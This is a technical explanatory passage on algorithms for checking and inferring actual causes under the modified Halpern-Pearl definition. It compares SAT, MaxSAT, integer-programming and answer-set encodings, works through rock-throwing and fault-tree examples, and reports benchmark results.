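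The library later became part of a larger project. Ibrahim's dissertation, *An Actual Causality Framework for Accountable Systems* (2021), describes a toolchain that also covers how to build the causal models. Halpern was one of the dissertation's two referees.

### One formula for all contingency sets

For AC2, HP2SAT first tries the plain but-for test, with an empty contingency set, because this only requires solving the equations once. If the outcome still occurs, the library writes a Boolean formula F that describes the counterfactual world AC2 requires and passes F to a SAT solver called MiniSAT. F joins four requirements with "and":

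- The outcome does not occur.
- Every exogenous variable has the value that the context gives it.
- Every variable in the suspected cause has the opposite of its actual value.
- Every other variable either follows its equation or keeps its actual value.

To write the last requirement as a formula, let V be a variable with the equation V = E, where E is some combination of other variables. If V was actually 1, its part of F is (V ↔ E) ∨ V, where ↔ means "has the same truth value as". If V was actually 0, its part is (V ↔ E) ∨ ¬V.

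These disjunctions replace the search through contingency sets. A brute-force program picks a set, holds its members fixed, recomputes everything else and, if the outcome still occurs, tries the next set. F instead lets the solver choose, separately for each variable V, between V's actual value and the value given by its equation. If these differ and the solver chooses the actual value, it in effect puts V into the contingency set. If V follows its equation, it can stay out. For a single suspected factor in the 95-factor collision model, F needs only 94 disjunctions. The solver may still take exponential time in the worst case, but it can use one failed choice to rule out many others.

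Each disjunction enforces only one direction of an equation. Suzy's hit, SH, was actually 1 and has the equation SH = ST, so its part of F is (SH ↔ ST) ∨ SH. This is false only if SH is 0 and ST is 1. It allows the rock to hit without a throw, because the hit actually happened, but doesn't allow Suzy to throw and the rock to miss. In general, a variable may differ from its actual value only if its equation gives it the new value.

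Ibrahim and Pretschner proved in 2020 that F can be true exactly when a suitable contingency set exists. Suppose the solver finds values that make F true. Let W contain every variable outside the suspected cause that keeps its actual value. Each remaining variable has changed, so it must follow its equation. Because the model has no loops, its equations have only one solution once we fix the suspected cause and W. The solver's values are therefore the ones this intervention produces, and the outcome does not occur under them. Conversely, if some W passes the test, the intervention's values make F true, because the variables in W keep their actual values and all the others follow their equations.

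### Why the whole candidate has to change

AC2 allows any alternative setting of the suspected cause, but F covers only the setting that flips all of the cause's variables. For a candidate with ten variables, this leaves one setting to test instead of 1,023. Ibrahim and colleagues justify the restriction with a lemma stating that if X = x is a cause in a binary model, every alternative setting that passes AC2 flips all of X.

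To prove this, suppose that an alternative setting passes AC2 but leaves one variable of X, say A, at its actual value. The intervention also holds the variables in the contingency set W at their actual values, so we can move A from X to W without changing the intervention, and the outcome still disappears. If X contained other variables, they pass AC2 without A. They also pass AC1, because they are part of something that actually happened. X is therefore not minimal, which contradicts AC3. If A was the only variable in X, the intervention holds everything at its actual value, so the outcome still occurs, which contradicts AC2. Every variable in X must therefore change, which for a binary variable means taking its only other value.

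Moving A into W is essential. The lemma is true, but its proof in the appendix to the paper by Ibrahim and colleagues has a gap, because it removes the unchanged variable from the cause without adding it to W. The variable then follows its equation again, which might give it a different value and restore the outcome.

The lemma also applies only to candidates that are causes. Suppose Y = A ∨ ¬B, and A, B and Y were all 1. Changing A alone makes Y 0, so A is a cause. The pair of A and B passes AC2 as Halpern wrote it, because AC2 allows changing A and leaving B alone, but it fails AC3 because A suffices. If both variables flip, however, Y stays 1, so F has no solution and HP2SAT reports that the pair fails AC2. HP2SAT's overall verdict that the pair is not a cause is still correct, but someone who reads the AC2 result separately could wrongly conclude that no change to the pair affects Y,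 and miss that A is a cause.

If variables could take more than two values, every variable in a cause would still have to change, but the lemma would no longer determine its new value. F would also have to encode a choice of new value for each suspected variable, so the current encoding works only for binary models.

### Solving the rock-throwing formula

To ask whether Suzy's throw caused the bottle to shatter, let ST₀ and BT₀ be the exogenous variables that determine whether Suzy and Billy throw. Both are 1. The formula is then

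¬BS ∧ ST₀ ∧ BT₀ ∧ ¬ST
∧ ((BS ↔ SH ∨ BH) ∨ BS)
∧ ((SH ↔ ST) ∨ SH)
∧ ((BH ↔ BT ∧ ¬SH) ∨ ¬BH)
∧ ((BT ↔ BT₀) ∨ BT)

In the first line, the bottle does not shatter, the context is unchanged and Suzy does not throw. Each other line covers one of the remaining variables.

One can solve this by hand. BS is 0, which is not its actual value, so it must follow its equation, and neither rock hits. SH is therefore 0, which is not its actual value either, so it must follow its equation, SH = ST. It does, because ST is 0. BH is also 0. Its equation would make it 1, since Billy throws and Suzy's rock does not hit, but 0 is its actual value, so its line is still true. BT is 1, which is both its actual value and the value its equation gives. Every line is true, so Suzy's throw passes AC2.

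For Billy's throw, the formula contains ¬BT instead of ¬ST, and the line for BT is replaced by one for ST, (ST ↔ ST₀) ∨ ST. As before, the bottle stays intact only if SH is 0. SH must then follow its equation, so ST must also be 0. But ST was actually 1 and its equation also gives 1, so it cannot be 0. This contradiction rules out all 16 possible contingency sets among the other four variables, so the formula has no solution and Billy's throw is not a cause.

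### Checking minimality

A suspected cause with several variables also has to pass AC3. To check this, HP2SAT uses a second formula, G, which differs from F only in how it treats the suspected variables. G includes X ∨ ¬X for each suspected variable X, which allows either value, whereas F forces each one to flip. X ∨ ¬X is always true, so it is logically redundant, but Ibrahim and colleagues keep it so that every solution contains a value for every variable in the model.

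The library then goes through the solutions of G and counts the suspected variables in each that need an intervention. A variable needs none if it has its actual value, because it could then belong to the contingency set. It also needs none if it has changed to the value its own equation gives, because it would have changed without an intervention. If any solution needs interventions on only some of the suspected variables, those variables pass AC2 by themselves, so the candidate is not minimal.

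The table shows what happens when someone asks whether the two throws together caused the bottle to shatter. G has two solutions:

| | ST | BT | SH | BH | BS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What happened | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First solution of G | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second solution of G | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first solution, both throws have changed and neither follows its equation, so it gives no reason to drop either from the pair. In the second, Billy throws as he actually did and the bottle still survives, so changing Suzy's throw alone is enough and the pair fails AC3. The second solution is also the solution to F for Suzy's throw alone.

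The candidate pair of Suzy's throw (ST) and Suzy's hit (SH) isn't minimal either. G has a solution in which both are 0. SH has changed, but the candidate doesn't need to include it, because the equation SH = ST already gives 0 when an intervention stops Suzy from throwing.

Any solution of F is also a solution of G, since G allows more values. Ibrahim and colleagues used this to write a combined version of the method that lists the solutions of G only once. It decides AC2 from the solutions in which every suspected variable has flipped, and AC3 from the full list.

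### Finding the smallest contingency set

When F has a solution, HP2SAT reports as the contingency set every variable outside the candidate that kept its actual value. For Suzy's throw, it reports BH and BT. BT is unnecessary, because Billy throws whether or not BT is held fixed. The extra variable doesn't affect AC2, which only requires that some set exist, but it would give the wrong degree of responsibility. With one variable changed and two held fixed, Suzy's degree would be 1/3 instead of 1/2.

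An optional extension finds the smallest contingency set. It lists all solutions of F and, in each, removes from the contingency set every variable whose equation already gives its actual value. It then returns the smallest resulting set. In the example, the equation for BT gives 1, its actual value, so BT is removed. The equation for BH gives 1 although BH is actually 0, so BH stays, and the contingency set is {BH}.

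The extension has to list every solution of F, because one solution might hold fewer variables than another at values that differ from what their equations give. This applies even when the suspected cause is a single event and needs no minimality check.

### Why listing every solution is the weak point

A SAT solver normally stops at the first solution it finds. Finding all of them, a task known as All-SAT, is harder because a formula can have exponentially many. The usual method is to add a clause that forbids the last solution and run the solver again, so the formula and the memory it uses grow with every solution.

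The forest fire from the first section shows how quickly the number of solutions can grow. Lightning and a dropped match each suffice to burn the forest, so the cause is the pair of them. Suppose we add witnesses who have no effect on the fire, each with a variable that is 1 if the match falls and 0 if it does not. In every solution of G, there is neither lightning nor a match, but each witness's variable can either follow its equation and be 0 or keep its actual value of 1. Each additional witness therefore doubles the number of solutions. With 20 witnesses there are about a million solutions, and with 30 there are over a billion.

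All of these solutions are equivalent as far as the fire is concerned, but the minimality check has to go through every one unless it finds a solution showing that the candidate is not minimal. A genuine cause has no such solution, so the check is slowest for genuine causes. Although F avoids the doubling of contingency sets in AC2, listing the solutions reintroduces the doubling in AC3. Ibrahim and colleagues recognized the problem and left it for future work.

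The number of solutions depends more on how the model's variables are connected than on how many there are. Variables that the suspected cause cannot affect add no solutions, because they have the same values whether they follow their equations or are held at their actual values. The extra solutions come from variables that the cause affects but the outcome does not depend on, such as log entries, alarms and other side effects. A model built from the logs of a large software system might contain many of these.

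### The 2019 measurements

Ibrahim and colleagues tested the library on 12 models and 278 scenarios, each a specific question about a model in a specific context. They compared the plain SAT method, the combined version, the extension for smallest contingency sets and a brute-force program. They measured each query 100 times, after 100 warm-up runs, on a computer with 8 GB of memory.

| Model | Variables |
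|---|---|
| Five examples from Halpern's work, including rock throwing | up to 5 |
| Two abstract models | 3 and 8 |
| Theft of a master encryption key by an insider, with 3 or 8 suspects | 36 and 91 |
| Leak in an undersea oil and gas production system | 41 |
| Binary trees | 15 to 4,095 |
| The largest tree joined to the 8-variable abstract model | 4,103 |

An industrial partner supplied the theft model. The small examples served to check that the library gave the verdicts known from the literature.

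Brute force did not finish within five minutes on many of the queries about models with more than 30 variables. In the 36-variable theft model, a single suspected variable leaves 35 others, which form about 34 billion contingency sets. A brute-force search can stop early if it finds a set that works, but it must try them all to rule out the suspected cause. The SAT method took about a millisecond on the same model, so it was at least about 300,000 times faster on any query there that brute force did not finish in five minutes.

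On the largest models, the plain SAT method took between 3.9 and 7.9 seconds. Finding the smallest contingency set, which is needed for degrees of responsibility, took up to 19 seconds. According to the paper's abstract, the approach computes causality in less than 5 seconds for models with more than 4,000 variables. In the detailed results, only the combined version, the fastest variant, always stays below 5 seconds.

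The bigger reservation is that the only models with more than 91 variables were artificial and consisted almost entirely of binary trees. For the 4,095-variable tree, the library had to check whether some of the leaves caused the value at the root. A leaf can affect only the 11 nodes on its path to the root, and all 11 must change for a single leaf to change the root. The other nodes keep their values. Such a model has no witnesses, so the solver has few solutions to list, however many variables the tree contains. The 2019 results show that the library can process a formula with thousands of variables in seconds, but they are weak evidence of how it would handle a model of that size in which one event has many side effects.

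### The 2020 retest

A year later, Ibrahim and Pretschner provided better evidence by using the plain SAT method as the baseline for two new encodings. Their test had 37 models and 484 queries and ran on a computer with 16 GB of memory. For the 21 models with at most 400 variables, every method answered every query in under a second. These models included the 95-variable collision model and several models from the first test.

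The other 16 models were harder. Four were artificial, with up to 8,207 variables, and 12 were larger versions of the theft model, with 550 to 7,150 variables. The two original versions differ by 11 variables per suspect, so at that rate the version with 6,600 variables covers about 600 employees. Ibrahim and Pretschner asked 224 questions about these models, using randomly selected candidate causes of one to 50 variables, and allowed two hours per question.

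The SAT method answered 187 of the 224 and ran out of memory or time on the other 37. In the most extreme cases it finished, it took around 113 minutes, while both new encodings needed less than five seconds. Although the SAT method had handled a 4,103-variable tree in under eight seconds, it could fail to finish on a theft model about 60% larger.

Ibrahim and Pretschner blame the listing of solutions, and their results on the 6,600-variable theft model fit this explanation. They report that the program ran out of memory for candidates with two, three or four variables, but they do not mention single events, for which AC3 holds automatically and the library has nothing to list. The size of the model alone would not explain the difference, because F is almost the same formula for a single event as for a candidate with two variables.

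So the failures are also more informative about G than about F. One solver call is enough to check a single suspected event if its degree of responsibility isn't needed. Checking gets harder for joint causes, for instance when two employees each did enough to expose the key and the investigator has to check both together.

Ibrahim and Pretschner's slides from June 2019 already outlined a minimality check that needs no list. It adds to G the requirement that some part of the candidate be unnecessary while another part still needs an intervention. If a single solver call proves that the extended formula has no solution, no smaller part of the candidate would suffice, and AC3 holds. In the forest fire example, the solver would only have to show that the fire cannot disappear unless both the lightning and the match do, without considering the witnesses.

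In 2020, however, the two presented MaxSAT and integer-programming encodings, which can also find a smaller cause when the candidate fails the minimality check. The 2019 method has since been used mainly as a baseline, and it ran out of memory again when Özcan and colleagues compared it with their answer-set tool in 2025.

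## MaxSAT and integer programming: finding a smallest cause

HP2SAT checks minimality by listing every solution of the formula G, so it runs out of memory when G has too many. In *From Checking to Inference*, Ibrahim and Pretschner replace the list with a single optimal solution, the one that changes the fewest suspected variables. The method reports that the candidate is minimal if this solution changes all of them, and otherwise reports the ones it changes as the cause. An investigator who suspects ten employees might get two names, where HP2SAT would only report that the ten together are not a minimal cause.

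The paper gives two versions of this check, one for an ILP solver and one for a MaxSAT solver. It adds a third program, ILPwhy, which needs no suspects. All three apply the modified HP definition to binary models without loops.

### Counting the variables that change

G describes a world without the outcome, in which only the suspected variables may take either value regardless of their equations. Let ℓ be the number of suspected variables, xᵢ the actual value of the i-th one and xᵢ′ its value in a solution of G. Ibrahim and Pretschner define

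distance = d(1) + d(2) + … + d(ℓ)
where d(i) = 1 − xᵢ′ if xᵢ = 1
and d(i) = xᵢ′ if xᵢ = 0

Each d(i) is 1 if its variable has changed and 0 otherwise, so the distance is the number of suspected variables that changed. The solver minimizes this distance, which must be at least 1, because a cause can't be empty, and at most ℓ.

### The integer program for the two throws

Ibrahim had sketched the ILP version in his 2019 slides. It translates each clause of G into an inequality. A clause is a list of variables and negated variables joined by "or", and it is true if at least one of them is true. In the inequality, V stays as V, ¬V becomes 1 − V, and the sum must be at least 1.

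For example, the requirement (SH ↔ ST) ∨ SH in G is equivalent to the clause SH ∨ ¬ST. The corresponding inequality is SH + (1 − ST) ≥ 1, which simplifies to SH − ST ≥ 0.

For the candidate "Suzy and Billy threw", the whole program is to minimize d subject to

BS = 0, ST₀ = 1, BT₀ = 1
BS − SH ≥ 0
BS − BH ≥ 0
SH − ST ≥ 0
BT − BH ≥ 0
SH + BH ≤ 1
ST + BT + d = 2

where ST₀ and BT₀ are the context and every variable except d is 0 or 1. The last line defines the distance, since both throws actually happened and d is therefore (1 − ST) + (1 − BT).

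This program is small enough to solve by hand. Because BS is 0, the next two lines force SH and BH to 0, so neither rock hits. SH − ST ≥ 0 then forces ST to 0. BT can be either 0 or 1, because BT − BH ≥ 0 holds whether or not Billy throws. The distance is 1 if BT stays at 1 and 2 if it changes to 0. The solver minimizes the distance, so it leaves BT at 1 and reports Suzy's throw as the cause.

### The same check in MaxSAT

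A MaxSAT solver always minimizes the total weight of the optional clauses it violates, so the distance has to take that form. Ibrahim and Pretschner use one optional, or *soft*, clause for each suspected variable, stating that the variable keeps its actual value. Each has weight 1, so the cost of a solution equals its distance. The compulsory, or *hard*, clauses contain G and two further requirements:

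- At least one suspected variable does not keep its actual value.
- At least one suspected variable does not follow its equation.

The two requirements replace the lower bound on the distance, which MaxSAT cannot express directly. They are a safeguard, because G already implies both if the outcome actually occurred. A world without the outcome must differ from the actual one somewhere. In a model without loops, the earliest variable that differs must depart from its equation, and under G only suspected variables can do so.

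For the two throws, both requirements reduce to ¬(ST ∧ BT), because each throw's equation gives its actual value of 1. The soft clauses are ST and BT. As in the integer program, the hard clauses force ST to 0, so every solution violates the soft clause ST. The best solution keeps BT at 1 and violates only that clause, which again makes Suzy's throw the cause.

### When the distance is too large

The distance counts every suspected variable that changes, even one that would have changed without an intervention on it, so the method as published can report too large a cause. Suppose the context sets A to 1, the equations are B = A and E = A ∨ B, and we ask whether A and B together caused E = 1. Setting A to 0 makes B and then E 0, so A is a cause by itself and the pair fails AC3.

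In the encoding, E can be 0 only if A and B are both 0, so the only solution has a distance of 2. This equals the candidate's size, so the pair counts as minimal under the paper's rule for interpreting results. This error occurs in both the ILP and MaxSAT versions. HP2SAT avoids it because its minimality check ignores a suspected variable that has changed to the value its own equation gives, as B has here.

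Ibrahim and Pretschner prove that the optimization problem has a solution exactly when the candidate or some part of it is a cause. The example is consistent with that theorem, since A is part of the candidate and the problem has a solution. The mistake is treating the solution with the smallest distance as a minimal cause. The proof puts every suspected variable outside the cause into the contingency set, where it keeps its actual value. But if B keeps its value of 1, E stays 1. Ibrahim and Pretschner's Java library may treat such variables differently from the published description.

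The error can occur only if one suspected variable affects another. *Causality-Based Fault Localization* (2026), a paper on software faults, notes that applications often use models in which independent inputs determine one outcome. The error cannot occur in those models. It also cannot occur in a tree with the outcome at its root. If A affects B in such a tree, A can affect the outcome only through B, so changing B alone is enough.

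The fix is to penalize a suspected variable only if it neither keeps its actual value nor follows its equation. In the example, the soft requirement for B becomes B ∨ (B ↔ A). The solution then has a penalty of 1 instead of 2, and the reported cause is A.

### One smallest cause among several

Even when the distance is right, the method returns only one cause. In the 11–0 election from the first section, any six votes for Mr G together form a cause of his victory. If the candidate cause is all eleven votes, the solver returns one of 462 such sets. A reader who took it as the complete answer would conclude that the other five voters had nothing to do with the result.

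The method also misses any cause larger than the smallest one. Suppose D = A ∧ (B ∨ C) and every variable is 1. A is a cause of D = 1, and so are B and C together, since changing both makes D 0 but changing only one of them does not. If all three are suspects, the solver returns only A.

Like HP2SAT without its extension, neither version minimizes the contingency set, so a degree of responsibility computed from it can be too low.

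### ILPwhy: asking why without a suspect

ILPwhy answers questions such as "why did the bottle shatter?" without a candidate. Any variable that does not appear in the outcome might then be part of the cause, so the program has to sort the variables itself. It gives each one two indicators, C¹ and C². Constraints make C¹ equal to 1 exactly when the variable follows its equation, and C² equal to 1 exactly when it has its actual value. Together they determine the variable's role:

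| C¹ (follows its equation) | C² (has its actual value) | Role |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | part of the cause |
| 0 | 1 | in the contingency set |
| 1 | 0 or 1 | normal |

To choose among the solutions, the solver first maximizes the sum of the C¹ indicators, which is the number of normal variables. All other variables are in the cause X or the contingency set W, so this minimizes |X| + |W| and maximizes the degree of responsibility, 1/(|X| + |W|). The solver then breaks ties by minimizing |X|, the number of variables in the cause.

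Ibrahim and Pretschner illustrate the order with made-up sizes. A cause of two variables with three others held fixed ranks above a cause of one variable with five others held fixed, because it involves five variables in total rather than six. It also ranks above a cause of three variables with two others held fixed, because the totals are equal and the smaller cause then ranks first.

The rock-throwing story needs both objectives. No single intervention saves the bottle, and four combinations of two interventions do:

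| Cause | Contingency set | Normal variables | Size of cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| ST | BH | BT, SH | 1 |
| SH | BH | ST, BT | 1 |
| ST, BT | none | SH, BH | 2 |
| SH, BT | none | ST, BH | 2 |

All four leave two variables normal, so they tie on responsibility. Preferring smaller causes eliminates the two that include Billy's throw. Suzy's throw and her hit still tie, and the program returned the hit. The paper accepts this answer because SH copies ST. For someone trying to assign blame, "Suzy's rock hit the bottle" is less useful than "Suzy threw". The paper mentions the number of steps between cause and outcome as a possible further criterion but does not use it.

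### Two ways ILPwhy goes wrong

ILPwhy uses the size of the cause only to break ties, so it can return a set that is not minimal. Suppose Billy throws two rocks at once. BH₁ and BH₂ record whether each rock hits, both have the equation BT ∧ ¬SH, and BS = SH ∨ BH₁ ∨ BH₂. Suzy's throw is still a cause by itself, but showing this requires holding both of Billy's misses fixed, for a total of three variables. Cancelling both Suzy's and Billy's throws also saves the bottle and involves only two variables.

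ILPwhy would therefore return either the two throws or Suzy's hit together with Billy's throw. Both pairs fail AC3, and Billy's throw is not part of any cause in this model. The error arises because ILPwhy maximizes responsibility over every set that passes AC2, although the degree of responsibility is defined only for actual causes. Running the MaxSAT check on ILPwhy's answer would correct it here, because the check would drop Billy's throw.

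Özcan and colleagues found a different error, which makes ILPwhy report no cause when causes exist. The program requires the variables in the outcome to follow their equations, on the assumption that they cannot be part of a cause. The counterexample uses the ordinary rock-throwing model and the compound outcome "the bottle shatters or Billy's rock does not hit" (BS = 1 ∨ BH = 0).

For this outcome not to occur, Billy's rock must hit and the bottle must survive. Because BS = SH ∨ BH, that is possible only if one intervenes on BS itself. Under the modified definition, the outcome has three causes, each pairing BS = 1 with one of ST = 1, SH = 1 or BH = 0. ILPwhy can't find any of them because they all include BS.

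This refutes Ibrahim and Pretschner's second theorem, which states that ILPwhy's formula has a solution exactly when some set of variables passes AC2. The printed formula omits the equations of the outcome's variables to save space, and the proof uses this shortened formula, so the restriction that causes the error does not appear in the proof.

Removing the restriction would fix the counterexample but, as Özcan and colleagues point out, create another problem. When the effect to be explained is the bottle shattering (BS), the program could intervene on BS alone. One intervention is the fewest possible, so the program would return BS as its own cause.

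### The 2020 measurements

Ibrahim and Pretschner used Gurobi to solve the integer programs and Open-WBO to solve the MaxSAT programs. Both versions of the check answered all 224 questions about the large models. The hardest took about 70 seconds with MaxSAT and about 100 with ILP, whereas HP2SAT had failed to answer 37 of the questions within two hours.

| Model | ILP check | MaxSAT check | ILPwhy |
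|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-based, 4,103 variables | about 5 s | about 2 s | 8 s |
| Tree-based, 8,207 variables | not reported | not reported | 63 s |
| Key theft, 5,500 variables | not reported | not reported | 280 s |
| Key theft, 6,600 variables | not reported | not reported | 1,400 s |
| Key theft, 7,150 variables | 98 s | 71 s | out of memory |

The checking times for the 4,103-variable model come from questions in which the candidate cause was too large. The candidates had 5 to 50 variables, and the programs found causes of 2, 5 and 11 variables inside them.

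MaxSAT was usually faster than ILP and used less memory. According to the paper, this is because MaxSAT takes logical clauses directly, while ILP first needs them translated into inequalities. The translation matters most for easy questions, and the gap narrowed on difficult ones. Another reason given is that Open-WBO does well on problems with many hard clauses, which G supplies.

ILPwhy is slower because any variable outside the outcome could be part of the cause. It solved 63 of 67 queries about large models, and its running time depended heavily on the kind of model. The 8,207-variable model took about a minute, but the 6,600-variable theft model took more than 23 minutes. Increasing the theft model from 5,500 to 6,600 variables made the running time five times as long.

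Memory appears to have been the limit. Özcan and colleagues later ran ILPwhy on a computer with 32 GB, twice as much as in the original test. It answered all 187 inference questions in the benchmark within ten minutes each, using up to 18 GB.

There is less evidence about accuracy than about speed. Ibrahim and Pretschner report checking their answers against published ones only for the smaller models. After finding the error with outcome variables, Özcan and colleagues looked for benchmark questions that ILPwhy would answer wrongly and found none. The known errors therefore don't undermine the timings, but they could still occur with a new model.

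### Causes and cut sets

Engineers had programs that traced failures to their sources long before anyone automated the HP definition. Ibrahim and Pretschner compare their method with the minimal cut sets of fault trees. In their view, a minimal cut set roughly meets AC1 and AC3, because it is sufficient for the failure and contains nothing unnecessary. It does not meet AC2, because nobody tests whether the failure would have happened anyway.

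*Actual causality in fault trees* (Caltais, Lopuhaä-Zwakenberg and Stoelinga, 2026) works out exactly how cut sets relate to causes in standard fault trees, which contain only AND and OR gates. Its example is a lock in Utrecht with a "fish doorbell". Members of the public watch an underwater camera online and ring the bell when fish are waiting, and the lock operator can also watch the camera. The lock stays closed if the electricity fails, or if neither the public nor the operator acts. The minimal cut sets are therefore {electricity} and {public, operator}.

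Which failures count as causes depends on what actually failed:

| What failed | Minimal cut sets that occurred | Causes under the modified definition |
|---|---|---|
| public, operator | {public, operator} | {public} and {operator} |
| electricity, public | {electricity} | {electricity} |
| all three | {electricity} and {public, operator} | {electricity, public} and {electricity, operator} |

Whereas a cut set is enough to keep the lock shut, a cause is a smallest set of actual failures whose absence would have let it open. In the first row, either the public or the operator could have prevented the failure, so each is a cause alone and the pair is not minimal. In the last row, the lock would have opened only with electricity and with someone to raise the alert. (The paper's own example for this case names the public and the operator as the cause, which contradicts its tree, because the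 electricity failure would still have kept the lock shut.)

Caltais and colleagues show that ordinary fault-tree software can compute these causes. One removes everything that didn't fail from the tree, swaps the AND and OR gates, and computes the new tree's minimal cut sets. With all three failures, the new tree is electricity ∧ (public ∨ operator), and its minimal cut sets are the two causes in the last row. Listing all the causes can still take exponential time, but checking one candidate is fast. One evaluates the tree with the whole candidate repaired, then once for each member with that member left broken and the rest of the candidate repaired.

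Ibrahim and Pretschner are right that cut sets are not causes, but in this class of models the same software can find both. The equivalence holds because a standard fault tree contains no "not", so repairing one part can never break another. Contingency sets therefore make no difference, and the plain but-for test is enough for AC2. The rock-throwing model falls outside this class because Billy's rock hits only if Suzy's does *not*. Finding causes in cases of preemption like this still requires a method that searches for contingency sets.

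### Causes and diagnoses

In *model-based diagnosis*, an engineer describes how each component behaves when it works and compares the description with what the system did. If the two conflict, a diagnosis is a set of components that would remove the conflict if they were faulty. Ibrahim and Pretschner classify both diagnoses and cut sets as sufficient causes that involve no counterfactual test.

Bertossi (2026), in *Reconciling Consistency-Based Diagnosis with Actual-Causality-Based Explanations*, disagrees and shows that a diagnosis problem can be restated as a causal one. His example is a circuit in which an AND gate receives a = 1 and b = 0, and an OR gate receives the AND gate's output and c = 1. The circuit should output 1 but outputs 0, which contradicts the assumption that both gates work. Dropping that assumption for the OR gate removes the contradiction, so {OR gate} is a diagnosis.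 Dropping it only for the AND gate does not, because a working OR gate would still output 1 when c = 1.

Bertossi treats the contradiction as the outcome and the assumptions "this gate works" as the variables that can be intervened on. He shows that a component is an actual cause exactly when it belongs to a minimal diagnosis, and that the rest of that diagnosis is its contingency set. The OR gate's degree of responsibility is 1 and the AND gate's is 0. Salimi and Bertossi (2014) had already used diagnosis to find causes for the answers to database queries. Ibrahim and Pretschner cite that work but consider it too restricted for general use because its causal models have no equations.

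Bertossi's definition follows the older HP versions, in which a contingency may change other variables. Under the modified definition, the assumptions in a minimal diagnosis together form one cause. These assumptions are independent, so holding some of them fixed has no effect. The distance objective is also reliable here, and MaxSAT would return a smallest diagnosis.

Diagnosis therefore involves a counterfactual about the engineer's assumptions. Suppose two components in series should each pass on a signal of 1, but the final output is 0. A fault in either would explain this, so each forms a minimal diagnosis by itself and has a degree of responsibility of 1. Perhaps only one is broken, and the observations don't show which. AC1 requires a cause to have actually happened, so someone has to inspect the components before a causal model of the physical circuit can identify the fault that caused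 the wrong output.

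## An answer-set solver that lists every cause

The MaxSAT check and ILPwhy return only one cause each, even when an outcome has several. In 2025 Özcan and colleagues, at Imperial College London, released a tool that returns every cause under the modified HP definition, together with the contingency sets that establish each one. It works on binary models without loops. The tool uses one encoding in answer-set programming (ASP) for checking, finding and inferring.

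### The rock-throwing story as a logic program

An ASP rule has a head, an arrow and a body. For example, bs ← sh means that the bottle shatters if Suzy's rock hits. A rule with no body states a fact. The rock-throwing story takes eight rules:

st₀
bt₀
st ← st₀
bt ← bt₀
sh ← st
bh ← bt, not sh
bs ← sh
bs ← bh

The two facts at the top give the context, and the other rules give the equations. A comma means "and". The equation BS = SH ∨ BH becomes two rules, because either hit is enough.

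"Not" stands for *default negation*. The condition "not sh" holds if the program gives no way to derive sh. To decide whether a set of facts is a stable model, one deletes every rule with a "not" condition that the set contradicts, removes the remaining "not" conditions and derives everything that follows from the rules that are left. The set is stable if the derived facts are exactly the facts in the set.

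The set {st₀, bt₀, st, bt, sh, bs} is stable. It contains sh, so we remove the rule for bh, and the remaining rules derive exactly these six facts. If we replace sh with bh, the rule for bh stays and becomes bh ← bt, but the rules also derive sh from st. The new set lacks sh, so it isn't stable.

Özcan and colleagues show that a program built this way has exactly one stable model, which contains the variables whose value is 1. To check AC1, the tool only has to look up the candidate and the outcome in that model.

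### Dropping variables that cannot matter

Before it tests AC2, the tool reduces the model to the variables on a causal path from the candidate to the outcome, including those at both ends. Any other variable that feeds into these becomes an input fixed at its actual value. If the question is whether Suzy's hit broke the bottle, the tool keeps SH, BH and BS, and the two throws become fixed inputs.

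This cannot change the verdict, because a contingency set may only hold variables at their actual values. A variable that the candidate does not affect keeps its actual value anyway, and fixing a variable that does not affect the outcome leaves the outcome unchanged.

The reduction removes much of what HP2SAT could not handle. Before the solver starts, it removes the witnesses who multiplied the solutions in the forest fire example, and it removes alarms and log entries from a software model unless the outcome depends on them. It shrank some benchmark questions about models of about 8,000 variables to roughly 700 variables, so the size of a model alone is a poor guide to how hard a question about it is.

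### Choosing what to change and what to hold

A second program describes the counterfactual world. Its choice rules, written in braces, contain the facts that the solver may include. Let change(v) mean that the solver flips a suspected variable and hold(v) that it puts a variable in the contingency set. For the suspicion that the two throws together broke the bottle, the program offers five choices:

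{change(st)}
{change(bt)}
{hold(sh)}
{hold(bh)}
{hold(bs)}

The equations then allow for those choices:

st ← not change(st)
bt ← not change(bt)
sh ← st
sh ← hold(sh)
bh ← bt, not sh, not hold(bh)
bs ← sh
bs ← bh
bs ← hold(bs)
← bs

The last rule has no head, which makes it a *constraint*. The solver discards every model in which the constraint's body is true, so only models with an intact bottle remain.

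The program treats 0 and 1 differently because a variable is 0 unless some rule derives it. It holds Billy's miss at 0 by blocking the rule that would derive bh, and holds Suzy's hit at 1 by adding a rule that derives sh. A throw that actually happened changes to 0 when its rule no longer applies. The program has no option to hold the throws, since no other variable in the model influences them.

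Five choices allow 32 combinations, and three of them leave the bottle intact:

| Changed | Held at its actual value |
|---|---|
| ST | BH |
| ST, BT | none |
| ST, BT | BH |

Suzy's throw has to change in all three, because otherwise her rock hits. It must also be true that either Billy doesn't throw or the program holds his miss fixed.

The change facts record only interventions, not every variable whose value differs. This avoids the error that the published MaxSAT check makes when B = A and E = A ∨ B. Changing A also changes B, so the solver needs only one change fact, and the tool reports A as a cause.

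### Smaller causes first, then smaller contingency sets

All three combinations pass AC2, but only the one that changes ST alone describes a cause. To pick it out, the tool uses asprin, a system for ranking the stable models of a program. In *asprin*, Brewka, Delgrande and colleagues describe how users can define their own preference types, which the system turns into programs that test whether one model is preferred to another.

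Özcan and colleagues define two preferences and rank them. Under the first, a model is preferred to another if its change facts are a strict subset of the other's. If two models have the same change facts, the one whose hold facts are a strict subset is preferred. The tool keeps all models that neither preference can separate. In the table, {ST} is a subset of {ST, BT}, so the model in the first row is preferred to the other two, and the tool returns Suzy's throw with BH as its contingency set.

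This order enforces AC3. Suppose the tool returned a set X even though a proper subset of X also passed AC2. Changing only that subset, with whatever contingency set it needs, would give another stable model. The solver would rank that model above the one for X, however many variables the new model holds fixed, because the preference for smaller causes comes first. So the tool could not have returned X.

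If the ranking were reversed, the tool would give the wrong answer for this story, because cancelling both throws requires no contingency set and would rank above cancelling Suzy's throw, which needs BH. The conditions that Özcan and colleagues print for a minimal intervention have a similar flaw. Read literally, they compare causes only under the same contingency set, so they would accept the pair of throws. The program's preferences compare causes across contingency sets and reject the pair.

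Comparing sets by inclusion also makes a complete list possible. *Solving Set Optimization Problems by Cardinality Optimization via Weak Constraints* (2016) points out that a solution with the fewest elements is always minimal by inclusion, but some minimal solutions have more elements, so a search for the fewest misses them. In the example D = A ∧ (B ∨ C), where the MaxSAT check returned only A, the ASP tool also returns the pair of B and C, because neither {A} nor {B, C} contains the other.

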